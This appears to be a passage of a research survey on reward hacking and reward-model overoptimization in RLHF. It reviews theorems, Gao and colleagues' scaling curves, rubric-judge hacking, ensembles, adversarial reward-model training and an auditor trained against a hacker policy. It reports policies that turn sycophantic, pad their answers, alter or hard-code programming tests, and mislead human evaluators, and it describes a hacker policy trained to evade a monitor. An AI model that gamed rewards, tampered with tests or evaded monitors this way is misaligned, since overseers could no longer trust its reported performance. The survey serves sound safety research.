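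Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports their conclusion that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but their further claim that such rewards therefore "cannot be safely optimized" is too strong. They come close to saying so when they write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest a looser definition that ignores disagreements that lose less than some ε of true reward. Uniform accuracy gives a similar guarantee. If the proxy is within ε of the label score on every answer, then whenever it prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy is worse by at most 2ε in label score, so a robust proxy can be technically hackable and still nearly harmless.

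### Rare errors that are very large

Whether KL regularization can make up for an inaccurate proxy depends on how large the proxy's rare errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus an error and examines the error's *tail*, the probability that the error exceeds a large number t. The tail is *heavy* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and *light* otherwise.

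Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If a new policy raises the total probability of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1.5 points, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million a total probability of one in a million, the average rises by the same 1.5 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. The policy can therefore get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by putting smaller probabilities on higher-scoring answers. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, using the threshold of 1,000 would raise the average by about 1 point with a KL divergence of about 0.99 nats, and a higher threshold would not reduce the divergence for the same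 gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, some policy reaches any chosen average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models if the score depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while its true value stays no better than the starting policy's. These results hold even if the error depends on true value, but they show only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely raise both score and divergence, and that capping the divergence makes a high proxy score without a gain in true value more likely.

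Theorem 4, the reassuring counterpart, needs more assumptions. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Independence is the weak point, since a reward model's mistakes probably depend on the kind of answer it is scoring.

Kwa and colleagues show how easily the result fails when the proxy's error is not independent of true value. Let true value be normally distributed with variance 1. Let the proxy add noise of variance 4 to answers whose true value is within one unit of the mean, and score all other answers exactly. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and true value and the noise both have light tails. But very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting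 average true value at 0, but the calculation gives 1, because the better middling answers are more likely to clear a high threshold. With either limit, further optimization eventually stops raising average true value.

They also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. The small model's scores on 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then attacked the larger model with a gradient-based search, of the kind used to find jailbreaks, to look for strings with extreme scores. The best string scored about 2.2, against a baseline of about 0.3, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Producing that string 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only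 about 0.02 and add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model.

This last result shows the difference between attacking and optimizing fairly clearly. The attack succeeded by an attacker's standards, but a policy trained under a KL penalty would not benefit from what it found. The errors that threaten a regularized policy are in plausible text, where the KL penalty is low. But the search covered a tiny part of the space of strings, so larger errors could exist elsewhere.

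El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also link the severity of Goodhart's law to tails. They distinguish a weak form, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines which one occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this classification and aims to drop the independence assumption.

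### What weaker knowledge can guarantee

Developers can't check a reward model's error on every string, but they can estimate how well it agrees with human judgement on ordinary answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on this kind of estimate. It assumes that the proxy and true reward have correlation r on what a reference policy does, and may differ arbitrarily on anything that policy never does. The method trains a policy to do as well as possible against an adversary who picks the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

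Here the policy guards against possible hidden errors in the proxy, rather than acting as the adversary that attacks it, as in the agenda. The proxy itself is still as fallible as before.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the policy's improvement in true reward over the reference policy:

improvement ≥ r · E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[P]²)

Both rewards are measured in units of their own standard deviation under the reference policy, and the proxy's average under that policy is set to zero. χ² also measures how far the policy has moved, but unlike KL it grows very quickly when the policy favours rare answers. The theorem assumes that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy, and that the policy only gives answers that the reference policy sometimes gives.

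Even when the correlation is high, such a guarantee holds only under mild optimization. With a correlation of 0.9, which would please most developers, and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-2 sampling guarantees an improvement of at least 0.45 standard deviations, and best-of-10 at least 0.78. For best-of-100 the formula gives −0.60, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The policy won't necessarily get worse, since the true reward is unlikely to be the worst one possible. In tests on five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues found that their policies did better in the worst case than those from an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy.

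The amount of human judgement sets a limit of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A data set holds M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the possible answers relevant. For a policy with a KL budget of K, they prove that

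gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum reflects how far the policy may move, and the second reflects how much the comparisons can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average only a fraction p of those are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, because the comparisons give no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the second term is 6.4, so a KL budget beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise the limit on the gain, which is about 3.6σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit only to about 3.8σ.

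The proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, so the limit applies however developers turn them into a reward model. Under the proof's assumptions, hardening the reward model on the same labels cannot overcome the limit, but fresh labels slowly raise it. The independence assumption is severe. It means that a judgement about one answer carries no information about the quality of any other, whereas real reward models are useful because such judgements do carry over. Even so, Aouad and colleagues report that a curve of this shape closely fits their experiments with real reward models.

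## What happens when a reward model is optimized too far?

A limit on the best possible gain does not determine what happens to a policy that keeps optimizing after reaching that limit. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using an experimental design that many later studies copy.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions. A policy trained on human demonstrations generated pairs of answers to the same instruction. They always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

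They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gold score of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation. On average, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

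One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers from the policy, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a passage about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for individual questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, which the experiment treats as correct.

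### Two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α and β have separate fitted values for each optimizer, and both can vary with the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain in gold score per unit of d at the start of optimization, and β is the rate at which the average gain per unit shrinks as d grows. If β were zero, the gold score would keep rising in proportion to d.

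Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-10 sampling then gives a gold score of 0.83, and best-of-150 reaches the peak of 1.0. After that the score falls slowly, to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Halving β would double the peak score and move the peak to a KL divergence of 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm grows slowly, so the decline is more gradual. Some algebra gives the main features of both curves:

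| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gold score peaks | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Where the whole gain has gone | 2 times the peak d | 2.7 times the peak d |

In the second formula, a larger β *raises* the gold score when d is below 1, because the logarithm of d is then negative, and the curve has infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails for small d. They tried versions with a finite slope at zero, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found both formulas by testing candidates against the data, not by deriving them from a theory.

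"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports choosing its best-of-n formula from data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The experiment was then extended to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve continued much as the formula predicted. This is good evidence against simple overfitting, though in terms of d, the square root of the divergence, it is an extrapolation from about 2.4 to about 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula was chosen after the later data had been seen, so it could only be fitted to the early part of each run and compared with the rest.

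*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no satisfactory formula for the *proxy* score. Fits to its early part consistently underestimated how high it would go. This matters in practice because the proxy score is the one developers can see during training without extra measurement.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both coefficients for best-of-n sampling changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and β fell as the reward model grew. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a given reward model size.

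More data also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A model that always guesses 50 percent has a loss of 0.693, and reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the benefit came from new labels, not longer training.

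Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size.

The KL penalty is popular, but at a given divergence it only let the policy reach a higher proxy score, without measurably improving the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

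Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise or lower the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than divergence, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

### Does a smaller β mean a more robust reward model?

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the smooth fall of β with reward model size as a smooth improvement in robustness. This supports the modest reading of the 2021 proposal. Some reward models withstand the same optimizer better than others, and true quality peaks higher and later with the more robust ones.

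The experiment gives weaker support to the proposed remedy, because nobody searched for loopholes or trained a reward model on them. The reward models improved because they were bigger or had more data, which is also how ordinary accuracy improves. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for it. If that were true, developers could use a routine accuracy test to estimate how well a reward model withstands optimization, and would have little need for adversarial tests. For reward models at least, it would also count against the 2022 claim by Hendrycks and his co-author that general progress barely helps robustness.

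The result on policy size is harder to reconcile with the comparison to attackers. A more capable attacker should find more errors, but a policy five times larger didn't. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that this is because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy models the human demonstrations better but doesn't search any harder for high scores. They tested only two policy sizes.

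Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may not hold for models strong enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, unlike the ones they tested. Their proxy and gold models were both GPT-3-style networks, so the two may have shared errors that people would have noticed. The setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

### How much optimization a data set supports

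The 2022 formulas describe how far an optimizer can push a given reward model, but not how that distance should depend on M, the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in that relationship. The theorem by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM), where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a prompt. A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

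Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify a budget about 2.3 nats larger. In best-of-n sampling, multiplying n by ten also uses about 2.3 more nats, so n should grow in proportion to the data. The theory doesn't fully determine this growth rate, because the policy used to show that such gains are achievable supports a budget that grows only half as fast. Developers also can't easily measure p, so they can use the rule to decide how to change the budget as data grows, but not where to start it.

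Aouad and colleagues tested how the results depend on data in a larger version of the 2022 setup. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

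This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for growth with the square root of M and 57.1 percent for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the two logarithmic fits are too close to tell which formula is right for that proxy. Either way, returns diminish very quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 30,000 comparisons raises the peak about twice as much as going from 30,000 to 300,000.

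The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. However, they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

Their theory also helps explain the shape of the 2022 curves. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so further optimization never lowers the true reward, and the gain levels off. In this model, the amount of data sets the ceiling on true quality, while a fall after the peak comes from the reward model using its data poorly, so a more robust reward model could remove the fall but not the ceiling.

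### Language models as judges

By 2026 many proxies were language models that read an answer and judge it in words. In *rubric-based* training, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, such as "mentions the maximum dose", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive model from another company, also graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent.

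Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias would shift a curve up or down, but could not bend it downwards while the other curve rose. They concede that this doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the policy changes. For the runs without any countermeasure, their results were:

| Policy size | Medical: peak score | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
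|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The countermeasure was to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion earned reward every time. Leaving out half the criteria raised the largest policy's score on science late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but raised its peak only from 67.5 to 69.8. The method mostly reduced the later decline, as one would expect if the peak and the decline have different causes.

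*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that training with a stronger judge reduced reward hacking. The paper compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 percent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the criteria that, according to the training judge, the policy had newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge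 was still improving at the end.

Both judges credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. In this case, the stronger judge left fewer loopholes but did not eliminate either type.

These studies don't show a consistent effect of policy size. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of bad credits rose by about 25 points at all three sizes, which agrees with the 2022 result. In Yang and colleagues' table, the 4-billion policy lost the most points in both subjects, so the damage didn't increase steadily with size.

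Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policy size did have an effect. They trained policies to write short stories, using judges that read two stories and name the better one. With one judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they did not test this. They also compared policies by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. Both results could hold if larger policies simply diverge faster from their starting point.

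A second finding is evidence that held-out accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. On stories written by people, reasoning judges of every size agreed with it more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the reasoning judges produced policies with lower peak gold ratings. Those policies also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. When Raychev and colleagues used saved versions of a single reasoning judge as rewards, the version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent.

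This result may be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge answered without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the judges that did best. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a quick-answering judge in 42 of them, about what chance would produce. The difference between saved versions of one judge doesn't depend on comparing two formats, but it comes from a single small experiment. At the least, a developer can't assume that the most accurate reward model on a fixed test will also be the best one to optimize.

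The results on judge size agree more closely with the 2022 findings. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, the largest quick-answering judge, at 14 billion parameters, performed best among judges of its kind, but the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Tests with people and exact checkers

In all these experiments, a neural network supplies the true score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a test in a "realistic setting", but uses GPT-4o in place of the human. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies repeated feedback, simulates its labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

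Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They did not train a policy on them. They took a fixed set of texts and gave more and more weight to those with high proxy scores, then calculated the average human rating of the reweighted set. Writing K for the KL divergence, they proved that for small K

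gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

This formula has the same form as the 2022 best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but it is derived rather than chosen for its fit. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, a divergence of 0.10 nats should raise human ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations. B depends on the quality of texts with extreme proxy scores and on how skewed the proxy's scores are. When B is negative, the gain begins to level off.

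Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. On the summaries, with individual raters as the proxy and the other raters as the true score, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points. The prediction was off by 0.017 on average, or by 0.031 without the B term. However, they checked the formula only at divergences this small. Best-of-2 sampling already has a divergence of about 0.19 nats, and the 2022 experiments went to 10. The experiment therefore confirms the start of the curve with human ratings, but can't show whether human-rated quality later falls as gold scores do.

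Optimization can also make human judges less accurate, which is a problem for longer runs that rely on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's evaluations with known correct answers. RLHF barely improved correctness on question answering and programming, but it substantially raised human approval, so a gold curve based on that approval would have shown steady progress. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming tasks and, with a task-specific reward model, from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on question answering.

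*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used rules written as program code, so that a program could determine the true score of every answer. The study trained a policy of 4 billion parameters against deliberately imperfect checkers and measured its real performance with the exact one. In every repeat of the experiment, training against one lenient checker produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. The policy exploited a second lenient checker, with a different design, even more.

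## Does adversarial training make reward models harder to game?

Gao and colleagues made reward models more robust by making them larger or training them on more comparisons. The 2021 agenda proposed a more direct remedy of finding answers that fool a reward model and correcting its scores on them. Researchers have since tried several versions of this, and most either built on an older defence that doesn't search for errors or compared their results with it.

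### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task, with their scores combined into one. Developers hope that each model makes different mistakes. If five reward models give a bad answer 8, 2, 2, 1 and 3 points, it would win on the first score alone, but the average is 3.2 and the median is 2. Some developers also subtract the standard deviation, so an answer loses points when the models' scores for it differ.

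Coste and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with artificial labels that ensembles were an effective defence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

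Ensembles worked best when their members were pretrained separately. With the largest models, best-of-n sampling against such an ensemble produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, ensembles made overoptimization rarer but did not eliminate it.

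Training against an ensemble still left the gaming that every member rewarded. About 8 percent of the chat answers in the human comparisons were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out the numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores can agree completely on an answer that is far from anything in the data. An ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between its members.

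*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. The reward rose more smoothly with an ensemble of evaluators than with one, but late in training the policy's accuracy still fell while its reward kept rising. Later designs mostly try to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that share most of one network or average the parameters of several reward models. Sharing a network, however, loses some of the diversity that helped in the T5 experiments.

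Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges: a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. They found more gaming when PaLM 2 was the judge. A judge trained on the same data as the proxy probably shares some of its mistakes, which matters for the experiments below.

### Training a policy to attack

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to seek out disagreement between reward models and then uses what the policy finds as training data.

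The attacking policy starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack, R₂ a second reward model, and T the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning then gives the attacker this reward for an answer y:

R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y), if R₁(y) is above T

R₁(y) minus a large constant, otherwise

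Bukharin and colleagues scaled both models' scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. If λ is 10, an answer that gets 2 from R₁ and −1 from R₂ earns 12, while an answer that gets 3 from both earns −27. The attacker therefore gains most from answers that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates far below average. When the researchers weighted the two models equally instead, the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 16 percent in a test with a gold reward model.

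No person judges the answers at this stage. The method assumes that an answer is bad if R₂ scores it very low, and Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold model. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. So disagreement is nearly uninformative unless it is extreme, which may be one reason ensembles that penalize all disagreement gain so little. Bukharin and colleagues kept only answers that R₁ scored above T and on which the disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level.

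Bukharin and colleagues paired each of these answers with an ordinary answer from the starting policy that R₁ had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one too. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike.

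They also attacked three published reward models that had done very well on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Four people, who did not know which method had produced which answer, compared 50 pairs for each method. They judged the attack successful in 100 percent of cases against a model with 27 billion parameters, 83 percent against one with 70 billion and 79 percent against one with 340 billion. The first model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second did not penalize gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the third rewarded text without punctuation.

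Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times as long as was best for quality, fooled the same reward models in only 18 to 24 percent of cases. In the gold-model test, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The formulas predict this difference between attacking and optimizing.

The adversarially trained reward models helped. In experiments with human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiments, its best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, despite a concern raised in 2022 that robustness would reduce accuracy. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

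The judges are a weak point. In the human-preference experiments they were DeepSeek-R1, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and the same 70-billion-parameter reward model that the attacker had fooled with gibberish. That reward model was also the gold standard in the other experiments. People found that 83 percent of the attacks on it had succeeded, but the Llama judge found only 24 percent. Part of the gap may come from a strict rule that the judge had to choose the same answer whichever answer came first. Bukharin and colleagues also think that the attacks can fool such judges.

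The other weak point is the attack. Bukharin and colleagues reran only their own method on the hardened reward models. In the gold-model experiments, R₁ and R₂ differed only in the random order of their training data, so they are likely to share errors, and the attacker gets no reward for finding an error that both models make. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Attacks with a known right answer

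Adversarial training is simpler for images because the original label still applies to an altered picture. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) looked for changes to text that also leave the original judgment valid. If people rejected an answer, swapping a few letters in it should not make it beat the answer they preferred, and inserting an unrelated sentence into an answer should not raise its score. The method doesn't need a second reward model to identify bad answers, but it covers only edits to existing ones.

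Their training adds a penalty whenever an edited answer outscores its original. The penalty is the square of the difference, so an edit that raises a score from 5 to 5.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, and an edit that lowers it adds none. They trained on typing errors, on word swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, and on inserted sentences. They also moved the internal vectors that represent the words a short distance in the most harmful direction. A combined version used all four.

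The tests were much harsher than the training. An attack could make up to 512 successive edits, trying 256 candidates at each step, whereas training used single edits. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search makes a reward model look more robust than it is. These are their results for a reward model of 3 billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512:

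| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Word swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The third attack is the most informative because the training did not include it. It took longer against the hardened model but still nearly always succeeded. Training against word swaps gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.3 percent before training to 62.9 percent after combined training.

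Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against both kinds of reward model and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, compare the answers. Policies trained against the hardened reward model won about 46 percent of the comparisons, lost 40 to 43 percent and tied the rest, a small but statistically significant difference. Stronger adversarial training did not help further. Comparisons between medium and high strength came out 45.6 percent to 43.4 in one setting and 42.1 to 43.2 in the other, and neither difference was significant.

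That is a little surprising, because stronger training generally made reward models harder to attack. The additional protection may have been against typing errors and odd word swaps that a policy would not have exploited anyway, or the judge may have been too coarse to detect a difference. The high-strength reward model is evidence against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that held-out loss predicts robustness, because its loss was worse than the ordinary model's, yet it produced better policies.

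The evidence for less gaming is also indirect. The policies stayed closer to their starting point, and one language model preferred their answers. But Tamber and colleagues did not measure true quality during training, so we can't tell from their results whether any later decline in quality was smaller.

### Training a monitor

The agenda also wanted monitors that would catch gaming while leaving the proxy unchanged. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used adversarial training to build one. They kept the reward model fixed and trained two other networks. The *Auditor* is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability, A, that the answer is good rather than an exploit. The *Hacker* is a policy that tries to score highly without being caught.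 Apart from a KL penalty, its reward is

R(y) + 0.5 · log A(y)

If the Auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the Hacker loses only 0.05 points. At 0.01 it loses 2.3.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are answers that people preferred and that also passed a check specific to the task. For the exploits, Beigi and colleagues select from the Hacker's answers with a formula:

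suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is close to 1 when, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 7, G is 2. The suspicion is 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.8 if C is 0.1. Suspicion is therefore high for answers that score very high in an unusual way, and computing it again requires no human label.

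The two networks train in alternation, and the Auditor is also retrained on old exploits it missed. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R · A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. With γ at 2, an answer with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81 percent of its reward, and one with 0.2 keeps 4 percent. Developers have to set a sensible zero point first, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

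Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of gaming. A sycophantic policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. A policy can also pad its summaries, or pass programming tests by writing in the expected outputs or altering the tests. They ran several rival defences as well, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Test gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|
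| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so they give a fairly direct comparison between monitoring and the agenda's main remedy, retraining the reward model. Retraining helped, but the monitor helped considerably more. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a single repair that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer. That explanation seems incomplete, because the Auditor doesn't change during the policy's training either. The product of reward and Auditor score is a new learned proxy, which a policy can in principle get around too.

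They argue that the frozen Auditor is safe because it has already faced an opponent that was trying to evade it, which is more pressure than an ordinary policy exerts. They do not report testing this claim by training a new Hacker from scratch against the finished Auditor. Their closest experiment tests Auditors on kinds of gaming they were not trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, almost as much as one trained on length. But it reduced test gaming in code only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, and it was little better than chance at detecting it.

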